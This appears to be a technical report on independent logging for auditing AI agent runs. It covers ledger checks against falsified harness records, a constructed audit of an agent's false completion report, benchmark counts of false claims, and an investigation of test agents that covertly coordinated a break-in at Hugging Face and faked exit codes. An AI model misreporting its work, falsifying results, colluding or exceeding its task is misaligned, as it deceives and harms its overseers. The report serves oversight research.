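A harness has to call the model and act on the machine, so the ledger recorded both. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, and a tracing tool logged the processes the harness started and the files it changed. Both sets of entries went into an append-only database outside the harness. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team also confined each harness to a network whose only way out was the proxy, and no connection succeeded by any other route.

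The ledger and its main query took about 230 lines of code, plus another 15 to 26 lines for each harness to split its record format into units. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

### What readers of a single record noticed

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could do without the ledger. They made 115 altered copies of records from the Sonnet runs, each with one unit removed, changed or added. They refined the alterations until a model that saw the original and the copy side by side picked the altered one in 57.5% of pairs, not significantly better than guessing. Three models and a human panel then judged records one at a time.

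| Reader | Altered copies judged altered | Originals judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Sonnet did best overall but detected only about half of the alterations. Gemini detected more, but it also wrongly flagged two in five of the originals as altered. The size of an alteration did not affect how often Sonnet detected it.

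The same models identified what had been wrong with the code in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, but in at most 17% when they had only the final code. A harness record can therefore be very useful even to a reader who cannot tell whether it is accurate.

The team also gave readers the 28 falsified aider records described earlier, all of which had passed the harness's hash-chain check. Half were missing a reply from the model, and the other half had an added sentence claiming that the whole test suite had passed. When the team asked Sonnet whether each record was faithful, it suspected every record with the added sentence. But when they asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times. Sonnet also called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it said the same of 5 of 13 honest records, so this is little evidence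 that it could detect the omission.

Comparing the records with the ledger exposed all 28 falsifications. The search for omissions found the 14 missing replies, and the search for added text found the 14 false sentences.

### Text that only the harness has

A harness can legitimately save text that it neither sent to the model nor received from it. The reverse check, which looks for fabrications and rewrites, would flag that text as false unless a rule exempts it. Dai and colleagues needed exemptions for four of the five harnesses.

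| Harness | Unmatched text in its record | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| aider | A message about a badly formed edit, stored like a model reply | aider wrote the message and sent it to the model in a later prompt |
| cline | The full output of a tool | cline shortened the output before sending it |
| cline | Corrected tool-call arguments | The model's arguments were malformed, and the ledger's writer could not read them |
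| mini-SWE-agent | A note that an action was not executed | The harness adds it when the agent submits its work and never sends it |
| cline, SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent | The last tool output of the run | The run ended before the output went back to the model |

The exemptions depend on where text appears and what surrounds it, not on its wording. The first draft of the aider rule exempted any text that contained one of aider's standard error messages, but a forger could have exempted a false entry by quoting such a message in it. The final rule exempts a passage only if it also appears in a later request that aider sent to the model through the proxy.

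On 115 unaltered records from the DeepSeek runs, the reverse check raised 37 false alarms when it used only the exemptions that the team had named beforehand. SWE-agent accounted for 27 of them, because almost every SWE-agent record ended with a tool output that the harness never sent back. With all the exemptions, the check raised only one false alarm. The team wrote some of those exemptions after reading these records, so the lower figure is not a fair estimate of how the check would perform on new ones.

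An exemption can also hide a real change. In one GPT-5.5 run, the alteration changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output, and the check missed it because it exempts last outputs. The last output is often the final test result, which may be the entry an auditor cares about most.

### What the two-way check found

Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the GPT-5.5 runs began. The check read each record on its own, as an auditor would have to, with no access to the original if the record was an altered copy.

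| Records | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | Total | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the earlier exemptions, 1 with all |
| GPT-5.5 runs | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. To make sure it could detect a mismatch, the team compared unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged all 199. They later ran cline and opencode with GPT-5.5 under the same rules. In those runs, the check found 52 of 56 alterations and again flagged no unaltered records.

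This kind of matching is weak where text is repeated or where the rules do not read part of the record. Three of the fabrications it missed in the DeepSeek records were copies of text already in the ledger, so they had a genuine match. Two others were in parts of the record that the rules did not read, such as prompts from the harness or a user. On the Sonnet runs, the search for omissions missed some changes because the record held the same text twice and the second copy still matched. A model that had the rules and tried to get false entries past the check succeeded only by reusing genuine text, and a small correction to the rules stopped this.

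### Calls that SWE-agent dropped

The search for omissions also revealed the missing SWE-agent calls described earlier, a fault that nobody had planted. GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls in its 28 SWE-agent runs, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the saved records. Of these, 21 came from replies that contained several calls, which SWE-agent rejects. Another 14 included an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, and Dai and colleagues could not explain the remaining two.

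SWE-agent reported the rejections in its next request to the model, but the record omits them. The missing calls did not affect the files because the harness never ran them. They could still matter to an auditor who wants to know what the agent tried to do, since an agent's claim that "I never asked to delete that file" might be false even if the record contains no such request.

The search for omissions found 15 of the 19 records with missing calls. These findings do not contradict the figure of 0 in 84 above, because that figure covers only the reverse check and these omissions were real. Across 365 unaltered records from all three sets of runs, the team found 33 that would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from one harness, SWE-agent.

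### A failing test shown as passing

The ledger of model traffic contains what the harness sent to the model. If the harness changes a test result before sending it, the ledger will contain the changed result and still match the harness record. Dai and colleagues created this situation when a task's main test failed in the experiment mentioned earlier, which used mini-SWE-agent and ran each of the fourteen tasks once.

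1. The test process ended with a non-zero exit code, and the tracing tool logged it.
2. Code that the team had inserted into the harness replaced the printed output with a passing summary in the test program's usual format. It also changed the exit code to 0.
3. The harness saved the false result in its record and sent it to the model.
4. The proxy logged the false result as part of that request.

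The three records then disagreed in only one place.

| Record | Test result |
|---|---|
| Process log | Non-zero exit code |
| Harness record | Passing summary, exit code 0 |
| Model traffic | Passing summary, exit code 0 |

The proxy worked correctly, but it recorded the result after it had been changed. The model provider's copies of the traffic would contain the same false result, because the provider also receives only what the harness sends. Catching the change required a record made before the result entered the harness.

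The team compared the process log with the harness record using two rules, both written before the experiment. The first requires the exit code in the harness record to match the one the process returned. The second flags any step that the harness recorded as a passing test run although the test program inside it exited with a non-zero code. This rule would also help with the pytest and tail pipeline described earlier, where the shell did return 0 but pytest returned 1.

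The check detected the false result in all 11 runs that had a failing result to replace, and it flagged none of the 14 controls, which were ordinary runs of the same harness. This is a clear result for one harness and one kind of falsification, but 11 cases are too few to estimate precisely how often the check would work elsewhere.

The false results did less damage to the agents' work than the team had predicted. In 12 of the 14 runs, the agent fixed the fault anyway, and the real test passed afterward. In the other two, the test still failed, and an auditor relying on the harness record could have accepted a faulty repair. When Sonnet read only the harness records of those two runs, it correctly concluded that the fault remained. When it also had the ledger, it concluded both times that the agent had fixed the fault. Two runs are too few to prove much, but they suggest that an auditor should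 use a program to compare exit codes instead of giving a model the whole ledger to judge.

### How far the results extend

No run in the study lasted more than seven minutes, whereas some agents work for hours. On a long run, a harness may shorten or summarize the conversation many times, which could create more differences that need exemptions. Even in these short runs, aider sometimes asked the model to summarize the conversation and then left the summary out of its record. The ledger also needs at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checks, by the team's estimate. Their version took 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the ledger kept each version.

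The method also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. The harness could not change ledger entries, but the database's owner could remove the protections and rewrite the entries. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy was identical to the ledger's. Such copies can expose an operator who changes the model traffic, but only where the provider keeps them. When the team added cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. The provider also has no copy of the process log, so an operator could still falsify an exit code without contradicting the provider's records.

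An exit code does not record what a program printed. If the harness changes "9 failed" to "1 failed", the exit code is 1 in both cases and the check finds no conflict. Similarly, if the agent displays a configuration file and the harness alters a line before saving the output, the command's exit code is still 0. When that output goes back to the model, the altered line appears in the model traffic too. An outside recorder could catch such changes only by saving the output, or a hash of it, before the harness receives it.

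## A worked audit of one run

The run below is a constructed example with invented figures, but each command behaves as its manual describes. An online shop has 1,200 customers whose database rows lack a country code, and it asks an agent to repair them overnight. The agent has to back up the PostgreSQL database, migrate the 1,200 rows by filling in the codes, run the project's 214 tests, send the support team one notice, and drop the temporary table that the migration uses. In the morning, the developer finds this report:

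> I backed up the database and then migrated all 1,200 customer rows. I ran the 214 tests and they all passed. I sent one notice to the support team and dropped the temporary table. I changed nothing else. The codes were missing because the column had no default value, so this also fixes the cause.

### The records

The agent can act only through a runner, a small program with its own user account that starts commands and sends email on request. The runner writes the effects log, which neither the agent nor its harness can edit. Here is every entry in the log, with some fields left out.

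```
{"seq": 1, "time": "2026-10-06T02:00:04Z", "type": "intent", "tool": "shell",
 "args": {"command": "pg_dump --file=/backup/shop.sql shop"}}
{"seq": 2, "time": "2026-10-06T02:01:37Z", "type": "outcome",
 "intent": 1, "exit_status": 0}
{"seq": 3, "time": "2026-10-06T02:01:52Z", "type": "intent", "tool": "shell",
 "args": {"command": "psql -1 -v ON_ERROR_STOP=1 -f migrate.sql shop"}}
{"seq": 4, "time": "2026-10-06T02:01:58Z", "type": "outcome",
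 "intent": 3, "exit_status": 0}
{"seq": 5, "time": "2026-10-06T02:02:15Z", "type": "intent", "tool": "shell",
 "args": {"command": "pytest tests/ | tail -n 3"}}
{"seq": 6, "time": "2026-10-06T02:06:41Z", "type": "outcome",
 "intent": 5, "exit_status": 0}
{"seq": 7, "time": "2026-10-06T02:07:03Z", "type": "intent", "tool": "email",
 "args": {"to": "support@shop.example", "subject": "Country codes updated",
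          "key": "run-31-notice"}}
```

The runner crashed after it sent the email request, so entry 7 has no outcome. The other three actions each have an outcome entry with status 0.

A separate recorder in the kernel saves the name, times and exit code of every process in the run, but not its arguments. The runner starts single programs directly and uses Bash only for the test pipeline, so the list of processes is short.

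| Process | Started | Ended | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| pg_dump | 02:00:04 | 02:01:37 | 0 |
| psql | 02:01:52 | 02:01:58 | 0 |
| bash | 02:02:15 | 02:06:41 | 0 |
| pytest | 02:02:15 | 02:06:41 | 1 |
| tail | 02:02:15 | 02:06:41 | 0 |

The auditor also has records from two outside services. The database server runs pgAudit, an extension that adds audit entries to PostgreSQL's own log. The shop has set it to record every statement that changes data or table structure, with the number of rows affected. The mail gateway, which all the shop's email must pass through, logs each delivery. A file recorder also logs writes, but only inside the project directory.

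### Seven verdicts

| Claim | Deciding record | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 rows migrated | Database's statement log | 1,187 rows updated | Contradicted |
| The agent ran the 214 tests and all passed | Kernel's exit codes | pytest ended with 1 | Contradicted |
| The backup ran before the migration | Effects log | Entry 2 comes before entry 3 | Supported |
| One notice sent | Mail gateway's log | One delivery, with the key from entry 7 | Supported |
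| Temporary table dropped | Database's statement log | No drop command | Contradicted |
| Nothing else touched | None available | The file recorder covers only the project directory | Undecidable |
| Cause of the fault fixed | None available | No record shows what caused the fault | Undecidable |

### Thirteen rows short

The migration command runs a script through psql, PostgreSQL's command-line client. The option "-1" wraps the script in one transaction, and ON_ERROR_STOP makes psql stop at the first error. According to PostgreSQL's *psql*, if the script causes an error, the client then exits with code 3, and the two settings together undo everything the script has done.

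Without ON_ERROR_STOP, an exit code of 0 from psql is much weaker evidence that every command succeeded. In *psql*, a message to PostgreSQL's developers, Pryzby (2021) showed a session in which one command failed with a syntax error, the next succeeded, and psql exited with 0. Another message, in the Postgres Pro archive, describes a deployment script that missed dozens of failed commands. The message's writer noticed them only by monitoring the full server logs for errors.

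The agent used the strict settings, so the exit code of 0 in entry 4 supports the claim that the script ran without an error. The auditor needs the database's log to see how many rows the script changed.

| Statement in migrate.sql | Rows |
|---|---|
| CREATE TABLE country_fix | None |
| INSERT INTO country_fix | 1,187 |
| UPDATE customers, using country_fix | 1,187 |
| ALTER TABLE customers, setting a default country | None |

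The script looked up each customer's country from the postal address, stored the results in country_fix, and copied them into the customer rows with matching identifiers. Thirteen customers had no entry in country_fix, probably because the lookup had failed for them. An UPDATE of this kind skips any row without a match. According to PostgreSQL's *UPDATE* documentation, an update that changes no rows is not an error, so psql would have exited with 0 even if no rows had matched.

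The log contains no other update of the customer table, so the count of 1,187 contradicts the claim. A count of 1,200 would not have been enough to support it, because PostgreSQL's count includes matching rows whose values stayed the same and does not show whether the new codes are correct. The auditor would still have had to check the rows.

### The failing tests

The 0 in entry 6 is tail's exit status, which Bash returned for the whole pipeline, but pytest exited with 1, according to the kernel's record. GNU explains that the shell waits for every command in such a pipeline to finish, so pytest had already exited with 1 when Bash returned 0.

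Pytest's exit code of 1 shows that some of the 214 tests failed, but not how many or which ones. The process list contains only one pytest process, so the agent can't have been describing a later, successful run. The failure may be unrelated to the migration, and the auditor would need the full test output to find out.

### The backup and the notice

The effects log supports the claim about the backup because a single writer numbered the entries and recorded the end of pg_dump before it started the migration. The arguments to pg_dump show that it exported the "shop" database, which the migration then changed. The kernel's timestamps match this order.

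The evidence supports only the claim that the backup ran. According to PostgreSQL's *pg_dump*, the program makes a consistent copy of a single database, even while others are using it, but leaves out objects that all databases on the server share, such as user roles. The exit code is also less informative than it looks. In a comment published by PostgreSQL (2025), a reader wrote that the documentation doesn't make clear whether or when pg_dump exits with a non-zero code. Showing that the shop could recover from this backup would therefore require a test restore.

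To find out whether the notice went out, the auditor searches the gateway's log for the key in entry 7 and finds one delivery to the support address at 02:07:04. The search covers the period up to 09:00, well past the gateway's one-hour limit for delivering or rejecting a message. No email can bypass the gateway, so the log also rules out a second notice.

The agent had no confirmation of the delivery when it wrote that it had sent the notice. Its claim turned out to be true, and the verdict covers only whether the claim was true. A reviewer who cares about the quality of the agent's reports might still fault it for stating the claim so firmly.

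### A drop command that is not in the log

Before counting the missing drop command against the agent, the auditor checks whether a drop would have left a log entry, starting with what kind of table country_fix was. In PostgreSQL, a user can create a table for short-lived data by including the word TEMPORARY. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE TABLE*, the database drops such a table automatically at the end of the session, so the log would contain no drop command even though the table was gone. The logged CREATE TABLE statement for country_fix does not include that word. The agent called the table temporary because it needed it for only one job, but it was an ordinary table, which stays until someone drops it.

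The next thing to check is what the server logs. PostgreSQL's *Error Reporting and Logging* gives "none" as the default for logging statements, so on many servers the absence of a drop command would mean nothing. An administrator can make PostgreSQL log every statement, but its standard log contains the text that the user sent, which can hide a command:

```
DO $$
BEGIN
    EXECUTE 'DR' || 'OP TABLE country_fix';
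END $$;
```

This block joins two pieces of text into a drop command and runs it, so a search of the standard log for "DROP TABLE" would find nothing. pgAudit adds a separate entry for the command that the database ran, with the name of the table. pgAudit can't reliably audit superusers, the accounts with unrestricted rights, because they can change its settings, but the agent's database account is not a superuser.

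Log lines can also get lost on the way to the disk. PostgreSQL can send them to syslog, the system's general logging service, which may drop messages when it can't write them. The shop uses PostgreSQL's own logging collector instead, which makes the database wait when the collector falls behind. But *Update docs for log_collector about error cases* (Bauman, 2026) proposes adding a warning to the manual that a crash, power failure or write error can still lose messages, so the log may not include every committed transaction.

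The server in the example did not crash, and the auditor can also check for lost lines because PostgreSQL can number each session's log lines from 1 and add a line when the session ends. The numbers for the agent's session run without a gap up to that last line, so the auditor can treat the session's log as complete. A drop command with a simple syntax error might still be missing, because PostgreSQL's statement log leaves such commands out. That would matter if the agent had claimed it never tried to drop the table, but a command that PostgreSQL can't parse doesn't drop anything.

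### Two claims that remain open

"I changed nothing else" covers every file, database and service that the run could have reached. The database's log shows no changes beyond those in the migration script, and the file recorder shows only pytest's cache files, which the task allowed. The auditor can therefore support two narrower claims, one about the database's tables and one about the project directory.

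The tests could have written files elsewhere or called an outside service. Either would have happened inside the single pytest command in entry 5, so the effects log would look the same whether or not they did. The file recorder also misses some writes. It has no entry for the backup, which the agent wrote to /backup, outside the project directory.

The claim about the cause can't be settled either, but for a different reason. The database's log confirms that the script gave the country column a default value, but the agent never tested whether the missing default had caused the fault. PostgreSQL uses a default only when a new row is inserted without a value for the column. If the shop's sign-up form sends an empty string for the country, the database will store it, and new customers will still have no country code.

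The developer could settle much of this by signing up a test customer through the form, first on a copy of the old database and then on the migrated one. A missing code after the migration would contradict the agent's claim. If the code were missing only on the old copy, the claim would be well supported for sign-ups through that form, but not for customers added in other ways.

### The same audit with fewer records

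The next table shows the verdicts an auditor could soundly reach with only some of the records. "Exit codes" means the kernel's process list, which omits command-line arguments. The last column adds records from the database, the mail gateway and the file recorder.

| Claim | Report only | Log only | Exit codes only | Log and exit codes | All records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows migrated | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Contradicted |
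| All tests passed | Undecidable | Undecidable | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Backup before migration | Undecidable | Supported | Undecidable | Supported | Supported |
| One notice sent | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Supported |
| Table dropped | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Contradicted |
| Nothing else touched | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
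| Cause fixed | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

An auditor who took every 0 in the effects log for success would reach more verdicts from the log alone, but two of them would be wrong. The auditor would take the 0 for psql as support for the claim that the full migration ran, and the 0 for the pipeline as support for the claim that the tests passed. The auditor could avoid the second mistake by noticing that the command in entry 5 includes a pipe. The pipe makes the test claim undecidable from the log alone, and only pytest's own exit status contradicts it.

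The process list contradicts the test claim even without command-line arguments. Pytest is the only program in the list that could have run the tests. Either it ran the 214 tests and at least one failed, or it ran something else and the agent never ran the 214 tests. The list can't support the backup claim, because the name pg_dump doesn't show which database the program exported, or whether it exported one, since "pg_dump --help" also exits with 0.

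Together, the log and the exit codes are enough to settle two of the seven claims. Checking the outside services settles three more, all about effects in the database or the mail system. The log can't settle the claim about the dropped table. None of its four intent entries is a drop, but entry 3 names only the script, which could have contained one.

The backup claim would have weaker support if the harness had written the effects log. The kernel's list would still confirm that a program called pg_dump finished before psql started, but the name of the database would come only from the harness.

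### The audit note

A reviewer might file the following note with the run.

The audit of run 31 (6 October 2026, 02:00 to 02:08 UTC), done at 09:00, found three of the report's seven claims false and left two open, so the report should not be accepted as written. The database log, which has no gaps for the session, shows that the migration updated 1,187 of 1,200 customers and that `country_fix` was an ordinary table the agent never dropped. The test run failed with pytest exit code 1, which the pipe to `tail` hid. Entries 1 to 3 of the effects log confirm that `pg_dump` finished before the migration started. The gateway delivered one notice, which resolves entry 7, so the notice should not be sent again. It is still unknown what changed outside the database and the project directory, and why 13 customers have no code. The remaining work is to find those customers, rerun the tests without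 the pipe and read the failures, restore the backup on a spare server, and drop `country_fix` once the 13 rows are correct. Next time, the effects log should include the exit code of every program in a pipeline, and the records should also cover the full test output, file writes on the whole machine, all outgoing network connections, a test sign-up before and after the migration, and the result of a test restore. The migration script should also raise an error unless exactly 1,200 rows change, so that `psql` exits with 3 and reverses the migration.

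## Use in evaluations, incident reviews and law

Researchers already compare agents' reports with logs in benchmarks, and in August 2026 investigators did the same for a real break-in involving hundreds of agents. The records of the break-in had gaps, unlike those of the invented shop. European law will soon require logs for some AI systems, but it barely specifies who should write them.

### Completion claims in a benchmark

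*AgentSWE*, the benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, checks the claims in the building agent's final report and the claims the finished agent makes when it runs.

Builders wrote final reports in 61 of the 75 runs in which they created an agent from scratch or tried to raise an existing agent's score. The researchers compared each report with the actions in the run's transcript, the delivered files and the feedback the builder had received. They counted a report as false only if these contradicted it. An agent's later failure on hidden test cases did not count against a report about earlier testing.

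| Builder's report | Reports | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

This suggests that an evaluator with limited time should check claims of completion first. Admissions of failure may still sometimes be wrong, since finding no errors in 21 such reports is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%.

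In four of the nine false reports, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. A hash of the program saved with each test run would have revealed the mismatch without anyone reading the transcript. In another run, GPT-5.5 described improvements from a later version of its work. The benchmark had kept an earlier version, in which the relevant file was identical to the one GPT-5.5 started with.

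In the Editing tasks, builders add features to an existing agent product. The researchers ran each modified product on six hidden cases and compared its claims with its effect logs, the resulting state and its output files. Builders delivered something to test in 33 of 50 runs, and 13 of those 33 products made at least one claim that this evidence contradicted. A single contradiction across the six cases was enough to count a product, so the figure does not measure the share of claims that were false. An AI system proposed the labels, and the researchers reviewed them.

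The false claim about a commit described earlier came from one of these products. It prompted the warning in *AgentSWE* about "completed" entries in an effects log. Such an entry records only that a component finished its step. If that step was sending the commit, the entry can be accurate even if the local workspace hasn't changed.

An evaluator who checks only the final state can also miss a fault that shows up in the log. In another Editing run, a user cancelled a job and 80 late messages about it then arrived. The task required the product to ignore them. The job's status correctly stayed "cancelled", but the audit log grew from 1 entry to 81 because the product had accepted every message.

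The benchmark also uses exit codes as a first filter. Of 270 test executions of newly created agents, 139 ended with a non-zero code and scored zero. Some of these agents had checked their own output, rejected it and reported the failure, so a non-zero code can accompany an honest report. Passing the filter is weak evidence of success. One execution passed even though the underlying software refused all 53 calls that a modified product made through its new feature.

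### The records behind the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and coordinated the attack. OpenAI invited two outside organizations to investigate: METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three of their researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

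METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on July 7 to 13. OpenAI's report, published the same day as METR's, also covers the lead-up to the attack and the days after it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two reports do not independently confirm each other, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's investigation, and METR neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor checked its claims.

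The investigators had two main records, both supplied by OpenAI. The first was about 1,300 transcripts, written by OpenAI's systems, which contained each agent's actions and raw reasoning. The second was a copy of the messages the agents had written into the cache of a package repository, a server from which they could install software. Its 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. METR could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

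The message store was useful as an audit record because a separate program kept it, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. METR used it to test whether the transcripts were complete. The investigators sampled 15 messages about the attack and searched an early set of about 285 transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found it for 3 messages, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found it for 6. OpenAI then supplied a much broader set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to a specific action and 6 more to a particular agent. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

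The comparison applies the completeness ratio C = M / N, with N taken from a record outside the transcripts. It still misses some activity because agents also communicated through other channels. Some agents later gained administrator access to the repository, before OpenAI copied the messages on July 20. The investigators found no successful deletions and thought them unlikely, but could not rule them out.

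Much of the missing transcript was lost when the agents' containers (their isolated working environments) reset. A reset erased recent parts of the transcript and of the agent's memory but left its messages in the repository. One agent then found messages it did not remember sending.

METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, in which agents had arranged for a command to return false results. One agent found a way to falsify a command's exit code. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but their search missed some cases they knew about.

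Many agents also edited log files inside their containers. These edits did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by another mechanism. This separation seems to have prevented agents from rewriting old transcript entries, but not from adding false new ones. The investigators' report does not mention any separate record of exit codes that agents could not alter. Such a record could have exposed a falsified exit code.

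The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example in a server's reply. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds. The method was much less reliable where these moments were rare, and the worst error was about nine hours. The estimates are good enough for a history of the attack over several days, but they could put two actions a few minutes apart in the wrong order. A recorder that numbered and timed each entry would have avoided the problem.

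### What the investigation could establish

The main findings rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | The repository's stored entries, matched with transcripts | Agents used other channels too |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Actions in the transcripts, classified by an AI model | The model may have misclassified some |
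| Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 | Hugging Face's account and the transcripts | Little, since the two agree |
| Agents knew that the attack was outside their task | The agents' written reasoning | How many knew, since the check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts |
| Most agents wanted information about how the test was scored | The agents' reasoning, tagged by an AI model | Whether the stated reasons explain the actions |
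| OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6 | OpenAI's statement | The investigators did not check it |

Motive is the weakest part of the account. METR had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could give an agent several tags, and it tagged 97 as wanting access to the scoring program or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose understanding the scoring for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

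Logged actions don't establish an agent's motive. An agent that downloaded a private dataset might have been looking for details of the scoring program, for answers, or for anything useful. The agent's written reasoning is better evidence of motive, partly because the agents showed little sign of trying to falsify it. But it is still the agent's own account, and nothing outside the model recorded the motive.

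The tagging is another source of doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific instance of the model lying, but was not confident that it would have detected one.

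The investigators also could not explain why many agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. They suspected that some outside process had killed the agents, but did not examine the ends of the agents' transcripts. Exit statuses might have shown whether a signal killed the agents, but the report gives none for their runs.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

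Three provisions of the EU AI Act deal with the logs of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems used in recruitment and in some medical devices.

- Article 12 requires such systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the database searched.
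- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, to keep the automatic logs that are under their control.
- Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers, the organizations that use the system.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2026 amendment delayed the start of the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

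None of the three provisions requires an independent writer or an exit status. The provider's own harness can write the log, and the provider can store it. The phrase "under their control" determines who must keep a log, but does not require anyone else to hold a copy.

These duties will also not apply to many agents. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can run commands. The Act generally excludes testing before a system reaches the market, so its logging rules would probably not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

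### Standards in preparation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working-group draft called AIMS on managing the identities of AI agents. The version current in September 2026, which Zhao and colleagues examined, says that audit records must be tamper-evident and should let a reader reconstruct what an agent did and under what authority. This requirement applies only to those who choose to implement the draft, and it creates no legal duty.

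The draft lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. They include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log could therefore meet the minimum if it recorded that an agent asked to send an email but not the recipient. In separate guidance, OWASP, a software security nonprofit, recommends recording these arguments.

AIMS comes closest to requiring an independent writer when it deals with permission. As in the email example, permissions come from an authorization server, and a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not enough. The server's record shows what the agent was allowed to do but not what it did. According to Zhao and colleagues, the draft does not require a second writer for the agent's actions, and none of its fields would reveal an action that nobody logged. They do not mention a field for exit status.

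ISO/IEC 24970, an international standards project on logging by AI systems, bears more directly on what a log should contain. Zhao and colleagues describe guidance on logging as still in preparation in September 2026. They say that none of the documents they could read on logging and related subjects specifies which records would settle a particular claim. A supplier who follows such a standard might therefore not keep an independent record or save exit statuses, so a customer who wants these would have to require them in the contract.

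### Whether to require independent records

The strongest argument for a legal requirement is that companies have little reason to keep evidence against themselves, and the audit of sixteen agent frameworks suggests that few do so voluntarily. The Hugging Face investigation depended on the cooperation of OpenAI, which chose the period under review and supplied the data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* suggested that the law should force companies to submit to outside investigation after severe enough incidents, with access like that of US transport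 accident investigators.

Overhead is a fairly weak objection to recording, because the recorders described earlier added little delay and an exit status takes only a few bytes. Analyzing the records is much more expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days, and still had to leave some of its results unread. Records also do not stop an attack by themselves. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, although its systems were producing transcripts of their runs. A rule that required only more logs could add to the unread material.

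Privacy is a more serious concern because a complete record includes any private data the agent obtained. The agents in this case shared stolen credentials and private database records on their message board. Anyone given a full copy of the board would also have received this data, without the consent of the people affected. Requiring every log to be sent to an outside body would create another place from which such data could leak.

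Companies also have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI let the investigators read the transcripts without redactions, but allowed the published report to include only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. It also removed details such as the agents' budgets and some information about how it had trained the main model. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. This shows that outsiders can examine confidential records without publishing them. But readers have to trust the investigators' judgment, and METR acknowledges that wanting to keep companies willing to share information influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

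The law could avoid much of the difficulty by requiring a separate log writer only for actions with serious outside effects, such as payments, changes to live systems and connections to other organizations. The company would keep the log and regularly send hashes of it to an outside party. After a serious incident, investigators could demand the full log and check it against the hashes. The log should include each program's exit status, which reveals far less about customers or methods than full arguments and output do. Investigators would still need some of the arguments and output to find out what a program had done, so the law would also have to set how long the company must keep them and who may read them.
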